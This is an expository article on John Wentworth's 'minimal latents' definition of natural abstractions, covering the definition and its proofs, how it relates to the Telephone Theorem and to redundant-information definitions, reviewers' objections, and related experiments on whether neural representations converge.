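# Wentworth's "minimal latents" approach to natural abstractions

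## The question the 2022 post addresses and the ideas it builds on

The minimal latents approach is an attempt to define, in terms of probability, what makes a concept such as "tree" a natural way of dividing up the world. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed it in December 2022 in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work in that field. Roughly, the concept of a tree is the least information that accounts for everything trees have in common. Someone who has that information can learn nothing more about one tree by studying another. Wentworth had already published two other definitions of a natural abstraction. He argued that all three define the same thing, at least in very large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, and took this as evidence that he was on the right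 track.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

All three definitions serve a conjecture that Wentworth laid out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* in 2021. The first part of the conjecture is that the physical world allows compact summaries. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but one number, its angle, is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The second part is that many kinds of minds, including humans and machine-learning systems, settle on roughly the same summaries.

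In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan use the example of a mouse fleeing a cat to show why different creatures might use the same abstractions. The movement of each hair on the cat has no effect that the mouse could predict, because noise drowns it out. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would to most other creatures in the room, whatever they wanted.

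The hypothesis matters for alignment because human values are mostly about things like trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states of the matter they consist of. Anyone who wants a machine to act on human values must therefore give it these concepts or find a way to translate them into its own. Wentworth made this point in May 2022 on episode 15 of AXRP, an interview podcast about alignment research. He said that he cares about his pants and windows, and that a good account of abstraction would exponentially reduce the space of values a machine has to consider. If the hypothesis is true, a capable machine will have learned something close to the concept "person" by itself, and researchers can look for it inside the network. Otherwise, the machine might predict the world very well using categories that have no human counterpart, and an instruction about people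 would not match any of its concepts.

In a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth allowed that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, for example, would have no concept of snow. He claimed that the available concepts are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will not have notions that differ only slightly. Another commenter offered a harder case. Traditional Micronesian navigators, in the western Pacific, steer by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars, and some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge. The navigators and anthropologists had the same kind of brain and faced the same sea, but their concepts were badly mismatched. This is evidence against the idea that shared surroundings automatically produce shared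 concepts, though weaker evidence against the idea that minds can learn each other's concepts with some effort.

### Learning the word "apple"

Wentworth opens the December post by arguing that some weak form of the hypothesis has to be true. A one-megabyte image holds 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images. A rule for recognising apples assigns yes or no to each image independently, so there are 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules. Singling out one rule by brute force would take 2^8,000,000 bits, and a yes-or-no label on one image supplies at most one. Yet parents' experience suggests that toddlers need only one to three examples.

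The toddler must therefore do almost all of the learning before hearing the word. By then, the toddler already has some internal category for apples and only needs a label for it. Since the child ends up meaning roughly what the parent means by "apple", the process that builds these categories must produce roughly the same ones in different people. Wentworth extends the point to dogs and neural networks, which need more examples than children do but far fewer than 2^8,000,000.

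He credited unsupervised learning, which is learning from unlabelled observations, with narrowing down the possible rules. A commenter guessed that the vast majority of the narrowing comes instead from inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others before it has seen any data. A second commenter backed this with a calculation. A network with a trillion parameters of 64 bits each can represent at most 2^64,000,000,000,000 different functions. Picking one of them takes at most 64 trillion bits, a number with 14 digits, while picking one from all possible rules takes 2^8,000,000 bits, a number with 2.4 million digits. Choosing the network's architecture therefore supplies practically all the bits, provided the network can represent the right rule or one near enough.

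Wentworth gave his fullest answer on this point to someone else, who had remarked that toddlers also see many unlabeled images. He agreed and said these images help in two ways. Toddlers learn the general structure of the world from them, which is the process his definition is meant to capture. They can also learn sparsity. Most kinds of object, including apples, are absent from most images, so when a parent says "apple" with an apple in view, there are few candidates for what the word means.

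This explains how a child gets from a modest stock of categories to the right one. It doesn't refute the commenters' arithmetic, because the images seen in a whole childhood carry far fewer than 2^8,000,000 bits. Wentworth's position is compatible with that, since he attributes shared categories to the environment together with whatever priors different minds have in common. But how much comes from each matters for machines, because if shared categories come mostly from priors in the human brain, agreement among humans is poor evidence about other kinds of mind. Neural networks do learn many human categories, though a commenter on the 2021 post pointed out that a dataset of pictures with English captions will push a learner towards English-language concepts anyway.

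### Latent variables, entropy and mutual information

Wentworth represents "some internal category" mathematically as a latent variable, a standard device from statistics. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of fair dice and loaded dice, and the loaded ones show six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time. Someone draws one die and rolls it N times. The rolls are the observables, X1, X2, ..., XN. The type of die is the latent variable, Λ. No one observes it directly, but including it in a model explains how the rolls are related.

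Before the first roll, the chance of a six is 1/3. After one six, the chance that the next roll is also a six rises to 5/12, because the die is now more likely to be a loaded one. Tell the observer which type it is, though, and the first roll becomes useless. The chance is 1/6 or 1/2 whatever came before. The rolls are then conditionally independent given Λ:

P[X1, ..., XN | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] × ... × P[XN | Λ]

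A latent with this property is a mediator, because all the information one observable provides about another passes through it. Wentworth is interested in the case where each Xi is an individual tree and Λ contains the general facts about trees.

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The type of die is a fifty-fifty question, so its entropy is 1 bit, while a roll of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another. It is the drop in the entropy of the first on learning the second:

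I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

A single roll gives about 0.09 bits of information about the type of die and only about 0.01 bits about the next roll. Given the type, the mutual information between rolls is exactly zero. A thousand rolls are enough to identify the type with near certainty, and so are any 999 of them.

### Information at a distance

Wentworth published the first of his two earlier definitions in August 2021, in *The Telephone Theorem*. The name comes from the game in which a whispered message passes down a line of players. Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2, ... the versions that successive players hear. Each player hears only the version before, so the mutual information between M0 and Mn can never rise as n grows (the data processing inequality). Since it also cannot drop below zero, it must level off, and once it is nearly level, each further step loses almost nothing.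 In the long run, information survives only if the players pass it on almost perfectly.

Information about M0 is transmitted perfectly only if some feature of each message equals a matching feature of the next with certainty, as when every player preserves the length of the message, and that feature carries all the remaining information about M0. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint.

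In physics, things interact directly only with what is next to them, so information passes through successive layers of matter or moments of time. The heat of a toaster, for example, reaches a distant thermometer through layers of air. In a closed box of gas, chaotic collisions soon wipe out the details of where each molecule was, leaving only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Physicists describe a gas by just these quantities, or by equivalent ones such as temperature and pressure. The hypothesis predicts this kind of match between the information that survives and the quantities physicists use.

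The equality only has to hold in the limit. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to the length of a first piece, each with a random error of standard deviation σ, and then throwing the first away. Each copy is then copied twice in the same way, and so on. Each generation has twice as many errors to average out as the one before, so the average length changes less each time. The variance of the average adds up to σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = σ². Even after endless copying, the original length can be estimated from the strings as accurately as from one measurement with error σ.

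Jenner and colleagues wrote out a formal proof of the theorem and, in their appendix *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, warned against reading too much into it. The feature that carries the information is the probability distribution over M0 given Mn, and the theorem does not require it to be small. If every player repeats the message exactly, no information is lost and the "summary" is as big as the message. The claim that only a little information travels far in our universe needs separate evidence.

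What counts as "far" depends on a sequence of nested boundaries that the theorem requires. Each boundary, known as a Markov blanket, screens off what is inside it from what is outside. Different sequences can give different summaries. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, gave the example of a house with one antenna broadcasting *The Simpsons* and another, pointing elsewhere, broadcasting the occupants' heart rates. Wentworth agreed that the abstraction would depend on the direction of the boundaries.

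### Redundant information

His second definition, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (February 2022), removes that dependence. Wentworth starts from the observation that one can learn what pencils are like from any of a great many pencils. He makes this precise by resampling. Starting with a value for every observable, he repeatedly picks one observable, discards its value, and draws a new value from its distribution given all the others. The redundant information is whatever information the final values hold about the starting values after many such steps. Since only one observable is missing at any moment, information counts as redundant if it can survive the loss of one observable at a time.

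If the observables are human genomes, a redrawn genome matches the others wherever they all agree, and it has about a one in ten chance of carrying a mutation found in a tenth of them. A simpler example is a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always accurate, either one can be restored from the other. But if the record has a 10% error rate, each round of redrawing both has roughly a 20% chance of losing the original result, and after a hundred rounds practically no information about that result is left.

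The procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a common way of drawing samples from complicated distributions. In a finite system where every combination of values has some probability, the state eventually stops depending on where the process started, so the definition is nontrivial only for very large systems or for long but finite runs. Wentworth works through an example with n measurements of a stick, where each round redraws the length from the measurements and then the measurements from the length. The estimate of the length drifts by about σ/√n per round, or σ√(T/n) after T rounds, so the original length is lost if T grows far beyond n but preserved if n grows first. Likewise, a thousand rolls of a die preserve the type of die through a very long run of redrawing, but two rolls do not. Wentworth admitted that he was mostly ignoring the order of the limits and hoping a mathematician would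 clean it up.

His main claim was that, given the same conserved quantities, parts of a system that are far enough apart are independent, whichever boundaries define "far". For example, someone could measure a spinning gear's speed from any small patch of it. Once they knew the speed, they would learn nothing about a distant patch from the rattling of atoms in this one. The idea behind the claim is that information that travels far must be computable from each layer it crosses, so redrawing a variable in one layer cannot destroy that information while the other layers still hold it.

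This is less well established than the Telephone Theorem. Wentworth's sketch relied on another result, that a system with only local interactions still has only local interactions after one fixes the conserved quantities. Jenner and colleagues report that he later told them the proof was incorrect. They still gave an informal argument that redundant information includes everything the Telephone Theorem identifies, but they were not sure it could be made rigorous.

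### Starting from the mind

Wentworth calls both of these definitions "bottom-up". They begin with a detailed model of the environment and compute which information in it is redundant or travels far, in the hope of showing later that minds would find such features useful. Readers of *Abstractions as Redundant Information* asked about the role of minds. One asked whose probabilities the resampling uses. If physics contains no real randomness, the distribution belongs to some observer, and the abstractions may too, which would undermine the case for calling them natural. Another asked why Wentworth did not define abstractions as ingredients in the models that minds use to make predictions. He replied that he was working in a "God's eye" model for now, and planned to turn to the agent's perspective once the mathematics was as clean as he could make it.

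The December post approaches the problem from that side, "top-down". Wentworth assumes a Bayesian mind, one that assigns probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability as it makes observations, and supposes that it has learned the distribution of its observations as accurately as one likes. Two such minds make the same predictions about trees but may use different latents, because many different latents reproduce the same distribution. One gambler at the dice table may consider only whether the dice are fair or loaded, while another also keeps the result of the first roll in mind. Given either latent, the rolls are independent, and both gamblers bet the same way.

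Wentworth asks what the latents of all such minds must have in common. He proposes the minimal latent, a mediator whose information about the observables is also contained in every other mediator. He assumes that the minds share a distribution, which sets aside the question of whose probabilities to use without answering it. But if a minimal latent exists, two such minds will both have the information in it even if they organise their knowledge quite differently, and a word like "tree" could refer to that information.

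## The definition of a minimal latent and why it implies redundancy

Wentworth sets three conditions on a minimal latent, which he writes as Λ*. The first is that Λ* must be a mediator, meaning that the observables are independent of one another given Λ*. This condition is easy to satisfy on its own. For example, the full list of observables, Λ = (X1, ..., XN), is a mediator, because someone who already knows everything about every tree has nothing left to learn about one tree from another. But the list is useless as a concept of "tree" because it only repeats the data.

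So Wentworth also requires minimality: every other mediator must contain all the information that Λ* holds about the observables. If X stands for all the observables together, then for every mediator Λ there must be a chain Λ* → Λ → X:

P[Λ*, Λ, X] = P[Λ*] P[Λ | Λ*] P[X1 | Λ] × ... × P[XN | Λ]

The arrows represent information rather than causation. The formula means that anyone who knows Λ would make the same predictions about X after learning Λ* as before. For example, the gambler who remembers both the first roll and the type of die cannot have a minimal latent, because the other gambler does not need that roll. The type of die is not minimal either, though this is less obvious.

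The last condition keeps the definition tidy by requiring that Λ* contain no randomness unrelated to X, such as the result of a separate coin toss. Without this condition, one could add any number of such coin tosses to a minimal latent and still satisfy the first two conditions.

Wentworth warns that it is easy to misread what kind of thing a latent is. A gambler who "has" the latent does not need to know whether the die on the table is loaded. What the gambler has is a way of factoring the distribution of the rolls:

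P[X1, ..., XN] = Σ P[Λ] P[X1 | Λ] × ... × P[XN | Λ]

The sum runs over the possible values of Λ. The probabilities on the right define the latent by giving how common each type of die is and how each type rolls. Another gambler's latent belongs to a separate model, so the relationship between the two latents is not fixed in advance. The minimality condition requires only that some joint distribution over Λ*, Λ and X fits both models and obeys the chain. In *Natural Latents: The Math*, a later post, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell specify a latent by P[Λ | X] instead. The two descriptions are equivalent because everyone shares P[X] and Bayes' rule converts one into the other.

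### From mediation to redundancy

Minimality compares Λ* with every mediator, including some that no sensible mind would use, and Wentworth's main trick is to pick one of those. Suppose there are only two trees, X1 and X2. Then X1 is itself a mediator. Someone who knows X1 completely cannot learn anything more about it from X2 or from anything else, so given X1 the two are trivially independent. The same goes for X2. Both must therefore contain the information in Λ*:

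Λ* → X1 → X2 and Λ* → X2 → X1

Any information Λ* contains about the pair of trees can also be obtained from either tree alone. The definition mentions only independence, but it implies that the minimal latent consists of information fully present in each tree.

With three or more trees, a single tree is no longer enough to form a mediator, since the second and third may share something that the first does not show. But all the trees except one always form a mediator, because only one tree is then still uncertain, and it cannot be correlated with trees whose every detail is fixed. So the information in Λ* has to survive the loss of any one observable. This connects minimal latents to Wentworth's resampling definition, because redrawing one observable at a time never destroys the information that the others still contain.

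Being recoverable after any one observable is dropped is a weaker requirement than being recoverable from each observable alone. Suppose X1 and X2 are tosses of two fair coins and X3 records whether they match. Any two of these observables are independent, but together they determine the third, so all 2 bits in the system can be recovered after any one observable is dropped. The minimal latent here is the full list (X1, X2, X3), the same latent that seemed useless for trees, so a minimal latent isn't always small.

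### When a minimal latent exists

The argument so far shows that if Λ* exists, it contains only redundant information, and that information is enough to make the observables independent. Let R be all the information that one can recover with certainty after losing any one observable. Wentworth concludes that a minimal latent exists exactly when the observables are independent given R, and that R is then the minimal latent.

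For two observables the proof is short. R is something that one can compute from either, so R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent given R. Then R is a mediator, and it remains to show that every other mediator contains it. Take any mediator Λ:

H(R | Λ) = I(R; R | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

The equality on the left holds because a variable's mutual information with itself is its entropy. The inequality is the data processing inequality. Since R is a function of X1 and also of X2, two copies of R cannot share more information than X1 and X2 do. I(X1; X2 | Λ) is zero because Λ is a mediator. No uncertainty about R remains once Λ is known, so Λ determines R.

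We can also show this without entropies. Suppose Λ did not determine whether R was 0 or 1. X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so X1 would sometimes give R = 0 while X2 gave R = 1. But X1 and X2 always give the same value of R, so Λ must determine R.

The displayed line does not use the assumption that X1 and X2 are independent given R, so every mediator determines the redundant information, even where no minimal latent exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) builds its theory on this fact, which it calls "Mediator Determines Redund". The paper considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but use different latents. If Alice's latent is both a mediator and redundant, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's latent, whatever mediator Bob uses. The paper also shows that no other kind of mediator gives her this guarantee, since Bob could choose X1 or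 X2 as his latent.

It remains to prove that a minimal latent can exist only if X1 and X2 are independent given R. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 can be written as a table with a row for each value of X1, a column for each value of X2, and the probability of each combination in its cell. Since X1 and X2 give the same information about Λ*, the probabilities for Λ* given the row must equal those given the column wherever the cell is nonzero. They must therefore also be the same for any two nonzero cells connected by a path of nonzero cells, where each step stays within a row or column. These paths divide the nonzero cells into separate blocks, and Λ* can carry no information about X1 and X2 beyond which block they are in. Either observable alone also determines the block, so the block is R. Since Λ* is a mediator and has no further information about the observables, R must be a mediator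 too.

The same reasoning applies to N observables with finitely many values. R is whatever stays the same as one moves between possible combinations of values by changing one observable at a time.

Information theorists had reached the block picture half a century earlier. In 1973 Péter Gács and János Körner proposed measuring what two variables have in common by the entropy of R (Yu and Tan, 2022, *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*). In 1975 Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure, the least information about the pair that any mediator can carry. The mutual information lies between the two. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) shows that the Gács–Körner measure equals the mutual information only if the variables are independent within each block, which is the same condition as for a minimal latent.

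### A shared bit and a coin of unknown bias

Let S, A and B be independent fair bits, and let X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B). The table of probabilities has two blocks:

| | X2 = (0,0) | X2 = (0,1) | X2 = (1,0) | X2 = (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = (0,0) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = (0,1) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

S determines the block, and A and B vary independently within each block, so S is the minimal latent, at 1 bit. X1 is also a mediator but takes 2 bits because it includes A, and the full list takes 3. Both contain S, as every mediator must.

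Two flips of one coin have no minimal latent if the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two heads have probability 1/3, two tails 1/3, and each mixed result 1/6. The flips are related, since one head raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3, and their mutual information is about 0.08 bits. But no cell of the probability table is zero, so the whole table is a single block. This means one can read only a constant with certainty from either flip, and a constant cannot explain why the flips agree so often.

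The two flips have many mediators, including the bias and either flip itself. Another is a hidden fair coin that each flip matches with a probability of about 79%, independently of the other flip. This reproduces the four probabilities exactly. By Wyner's formula, which Yu and Tan give for pairs of this kind, the hidden coin also carries less information about the flips than any other mediator, about 0.43 bits. It still isn't minimal, because other mediators, such as the first flip, do not contain it. If the first flip comes up heads, the second has a 67% probability of heads, and learning that the hidden coin also shows heads raises this to 79%.

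Forbidding a flip from counting as a latent would not fix the problem, because the bias and the hidden coin do not contain each other's information either. A bias of 0.9 makes heads 90% likely, while no information about the hidden coin can raise the chance of heads above 79%. The bias could contain the hidden coin's information only if it were always about 0.79 or 0.21, but it can take any value.

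### The earlier theorem about scientific theories

Wentworth describes these results as essentially a repackaging of an earlier post, *A Correspondence Theorem*. That post was about the correspondence principle in physics, which holds that a new theory should reproduce the old one wherever the old one worked, as relativity reproduces Newtonian gravity when fields are weak. Wentworth wanted to know which parts of a model must reappear in any later model that predicts the same data. He looked for a variable U* that makes two observables, X1 and X2, independent once it is known, and that can be computed, possibly with added randomness, from any other variable that does the same. He derived the blocks by using X1 and then X2 as the other variable, and proved that U* exists exactly when the observables vary independently apart from a constraint f1(X1) = f2(X2).

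The December post adds the case of N observables and the connection to resampling, and applies the result to the concepts that minds use. The change of subject matters because most equations in physics are exact constraints of this kind. Wentworth acknowledged even then that "most" distributions have no U*. His remedy was to pool data. One particle is not enough to determine the temperature of a gas, but two large batches each give a precise estimate, and the two estimates satisfy a nearly exact constraint. He assumed without proof that a nearly exact constraint gives a nearly exact correspondence.

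### What the failure means for ordinary concepts

Most ordinary concepts are more like the coin's bias than like the shared bit. The type of die from the gambling example also fails the test. A fair die and a loaded one can both produce any sequence of rolls, so for any finite number of rolls the table is one block. A thousand rolls make the type nearly certain, but the exact definition requires certainty. Likewise, if any combination of individual trees is possible, however unlikely, the exact definition yields no concept of a tree.

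A concept that passes can fail after a small change. If the copy of S in X2 is wrong 1% of the time, the observables still share about 0.92 bits, but every cell of the table becomes nonzero and the redundant information drops from 1 bit to zero. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with two cameras watching one room from opposite corners. The contents of the room should explain why the pictures agree, but a little noise rules out an exact solution.

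Recovering a concept from a large collection with one observable missing is much easier than recovering it from a single observable. In the comments under *Natural Latents: The Math*, a reader raised the statistical claim that women tend to be nicer than men, which nobody could learn from meeting one woman and one man. Wentworth replied that the averages need only stay roughly the same when one person is removed from a large sample. This answer relies on approximation, which the exact theorem does not allow.

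Without a minimal latent, two minds that make the same predictions may not share a concept. Two people who both think of coins as having a bias will still understand each other, but their agreement must come partly from how they build their models, not only from the flips they have both learned to predict.

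## Large systems, and what the result shows about the natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's response to the cases with no minimal latent was to ask for less independence. He considers a system with infinitely many observables and allows a latent to leave some of them related. Given Λ, any finite set of observables must be nearly independent of all but finitely many of the others, where "nearly" means that the mutual information is below some small number ε. In symbols, every finite set S must lie inside a larger finite set T such that

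I(X_S; X_∉T | Λ) < ε

X_S stands for the observables in S, and X_∉T for all the observables outside T. Λ* must meet this condition, and every other latent that meets it must contain the information Λ* contains about the observables.

The original condition was too strict for a concept as general as "tree". Someone who knows only what all trees have in common can still learn about one bristlecone pine by examining another, so trees of one species are not independent given the general concept. A latent that made them independent would have to include the facts about every species. The new condition lets the latent leave out the facts about any species with finitely many members, because each tree is still dependent on only finitely many others. The latent must still include the facts about any species with infinitely many members. For the latent to be as general as the ordinary concept of "tree",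 the imaginary infinite forest needs infinitely many species, each with finitely many members.

A commenter suggested choosing ε to suit the level of detail. A large ε would give a general concept of a tree, and a smaller one would split the trees into groups that plausibly match species. One could then group the latents of those groups into genera. But the outcome depends on the first grouping. Someone who first groups trees by backyard, and keeps only a summary of each backyard, can no longer recover the genera.

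The post doesn't say whether ε is one fixed number. If it were, the definition would give the wrong result. Suppose the die that is equally likely to be fair or loaded is rolled forever, and ε is 0.1 bits. A record of the die's type that is wrong 1% of the time leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so it meets the condition. It also contains less information than the true type, so the true type isn't minimal. The problem disappears if the condition has to hold for every ε, with T growing as ε shrinks.

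### Information that survives any finite loss

Wentworth needs only one change to the argument from minimality to redundancy. He now uses all the observables outside some finite set S as the rival latent. This latent meets the condition automatically, because only the members of S are still uncertain once it is known. Λ* therefore can't contain any information that is lost when S is removed. Since S can be any finite set, Λ* can contain only highly redundant information.

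Jenner and colleagues later illustrated the need for this change with an infinite list, Y1, Y1, Y2, Y2, ..., in which the Ys are independent and each appears exactly twice. Any single lost entry can be recovered from its other copy, so under the original definition the minimal latent is the whole list. Under the new definition, both copies of Y1 can be lost, and the rest of the list can't restore it. The same is true of every other Y, so the minimal latent is empty.

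The coin of unknown bias has no minimal latent after two flips, but it has one if the flips continue forever. The proportion of heads then converges to the bias, even if the first million flips are deleted. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the bias is the minimal latent.

### The equivalence of the three definitions

Locality connects highly redundant information to information at a distance. Suppose each observable interacts directly with at most four neighbours. Then at most 4 + 12 + 36 = 52 others are within three steps of it, and the number within any given distance is finite. Information that reaches infinitely many observables must therefore travel arbitrarily far. By the Telephone Theorem, it has to pass through each layer almost without loss. It is then still present in the remaining layers after any finite number of observables are removed, so Λ* contains it. Information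 not in Λ* fades with distance, so only finitely many observables can share more than ε of it with any given observable.

On this basis Wentworth argues, but has not fully proved, that the three definitions agree in infinite systems where each variable has a bounded number of neighbours. He relies on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* for the claim that the remainder fades. The sketch there uses the result about local interactions, and he later called the proof of that result incorrect.

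He also expected redundancy and minimality to coincide without locality, and Λ* to exist in large systems generally. He said he had no proof or even a proof sketch of this, and invited others to find one. The case without locality matters because the trees in a collection have no obvious neighbours, and you can learn something about any tree from any other.

For observables with finitely many possible values, standard probability theory fills this gap, provided the condition must hold for every ε. Let R be all the information that survives the loss of any finite set. Number the observables, and let X_>n be all those after the nth. Since X_>n always contains R,

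I(X_S; X_>n | R) = H(X_S | R) − H(X_S | X_>n)

As n grows, X_>n loses information, and in the limit only R remains. By a convergence theorem of Paul Lévy's, the two entropies on the right then become equal. The mutual information therefore falls below any given ε, so R meets the condition. Any other latent that meets it must determine R, because large enough finite sets of observables determine R to any desired precision, yet no finite set gives any further information about R once the latent is known.

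This proof does not limit the size of R. If every variable in a system appears infinitely often, R is the whole system. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can carry the information that travels far. Jenner and colleagues objected that his theorems do not address the number of dimensions. He replied that he had been overexcited. He had been treating exact constraints as if they implied small summaries, based on intuitions from physics.

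Wentworth counts the agreement between these three different-looking definitions among his main pieces of mathematical evidence. It would be stronger evidence if he had reached them independently. By his own account, he noticed that the Telephone Theorem required redundancy, then worked out the resampling definition, and only afterwards found the intuition about learning from many pencils. The agreement is a good reason to think the three definitions describe one mathematical object, but it doesn't establish whether minds use that object.

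### Where minimal latents fit in the hypothesis

Jenner, Lang and Chan separate these questions by dividing Wentworth's position into a background claim and two groups of more specific claims. Group 1, the universality hypothesis, is about minds, and Group 2, the redundant information hypothesis, is about the mathematical form of abstractions.

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | The universe allows good abstractions |
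| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions |
| 1b | The abstractions they use form a roughly discrete set |
| 1c | Most general-purpose systems can learn the same abstractions |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use natural abstractions |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information |
| 2b | Resampling or minimal latents can define redundant information |
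| 2c | Most information in the universe is not redundant |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the main reasons for this |

Minimal latents enter the argument at claim 2b, and Wentworth told the reviewers he was less confident of it than of most of the others. If the claim is wrong, minds may still converge on the same concepts for reasons that some other definition captures better.

Even if claim 2b is right, it doesn't supply the discrete concepts of claim 1b. A gear's speed and temperature are both highly redundant, but so is its speed multiplied by the square root of its temperature, which nobody uses as a concept. A minimal latent contains all of this information but doesn't divide it into "speed" and "temperature".

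### Objections and replies

The reviewers wrote out full proofs of some of Wentworth's other results, but for minimal latents they found only an informal argument. They wanted a proof that minimal latents exist in a reasonably large and realistic setting. Wentworth answered that he adds formality only once he knows it is the right kind, and that academic incentives favour work that is easy to defend over finding the truth quickly. Jenner accepted part of this but thought that more precision would lead to true results faster.

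A more serious difficulty is that the definition depends on how one divides the world into observables. In the reviewers' example, two particles are either both to the right of a mark or both to the left, each within a metre of it, and their positions are otherwise independent. The side they are on is the minimal latent, and it can be determined from either position. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. A separation of 20 centimetres is possible on either side, so these two variables have no redundant information. They are still related, because a pair centred very near the mark must also be close together, so the particles have no minimal latent under this description.

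Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions over others. He argued that no one would naturally use a variable that mixes the states of five widely separated patches of space, and that describing the inside of a patch differently doesn't change the information in it. A physicist working on a similar problem in quantum mechanics commented that several researchers there also use spatial locality to pick out the preferred variables. Jenner was tentatively sceptical, because a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it combines particles that may be far apart, and because many overlapping local changes can add up to a global one.

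The weakened condition helps somewhat in an infinite system, where we can sort the observables into small clusters and redescribe each cluster in any reversible way without changing what survives a finite loss. The condition doesn't help with the two particles, because a finite loss can remove both.

A finite loss can remove all of a finite system, so the new definition applies only to infinite ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, ran into the same problem when he reviewed the closely related theorem about resampling. He asked Wentworth how it applied to windows, since "There are only finitely many windows!" He considered the shortcoming fatal but thought someone could plausibly repair the theorem. Jenner and colleagues made a similar point about distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost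 in noise long before it reaches another galaxy, so useful abstractions belong to intermediate distances. Wentworth agreed completely, said that finite approximation had been a major focus of his for months, and later admitted that it was harder than he had expected. His later work on natural latents takes up the problem.

He also agreed that his results did not address how minds encode information. The reviewers' example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled version of a message contains all the information in the original, but no one can read it. Two minds could therefore both contain a minimal latent without either being able to make sense of the other's version. Soares pointed out, while discussing a different theorem of Wentworth's, that even if a latent is small, there may be no small summary of what the observations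 reveal about it. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

### Experiments on the definition

Jenner and colleagues were also worried by the lack of experiments, since Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly empirical. They sketched an experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A researcher would first train a model to estimate how probable any image is. A second program would then compress each image as far as possible, with a penalty whenever a pixel still helped to predict the others once the compressed version was known. If minimal latents capture human concepts, the compressed version should contain roughly the digit and the style of handwriting. The same information should survive when the model repeatedly redraws the pixels, one at a time, over many steps.

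The reviewers listed several problems with their own proposal. The calculation might be intractable, and the program might encode the digit in a form no one could recognise. The smallest mediator also need not be a minimal latent, as in the example of the hidden coin behind two flips.

Wentworth had run some trials but not written them up. In *The Plan − 2022 Update* he reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules, and that this "basically did not work". He said that an attempt to compute "local" abstractions in an image-generating network "worked quite well". He later explained that this was a small MNIST network and that he had set a low bar, since he only wanted to change the picture in some natural way. Both trials predate the December post, and he told the reviewers that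 his experiments that summer had tested information at a distance rather than minimal latents.

In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let users change natural latents inside a larger network. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they came to consider the project a major mistake. *The Plan − 2025 Update* instead looks for feedback by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. The definition of a minimal latent therefore still lacks a direct test.

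### Evidence on whether minds converge

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a LessWrong post about universality, argues that minds share abstractions mainly because the minds themselves are alike. Its example has two agents that can recolour a grid of 36 pixels. One earns points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a black centre and a white rim. Each would form the categories its goal requires. The colours start out random, so the minimal latent of the pixels is empty and neither agent's categories come from it.

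Wentworth replied that if systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. But he expects full convergence only where the goals and environment reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire them. A 36-pixel game does not require such abilities. Another commenter suggested putting both agents on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's categories to predict its behavior. Soares suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would include a great many other abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and objectives would determine which ones it used.

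Machine-learning researchers have long asked whether separately trained neural networks learn similar representations. Much recent work tests the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on one shared model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Huh's team used 1,024 captioned images. For each image, they found the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar to it and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption, then counted how many matched.

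Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that this measure picks up only coarse agreement. For one pair of models, the overlap was 13.5% among 1,024 items and 0.8% among 15 million. In the larger collection, a vision model can match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches a caption to another about the same make of car in any pose. Two models of the same kind continued to agree as the collection grew. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that network size alone raises similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

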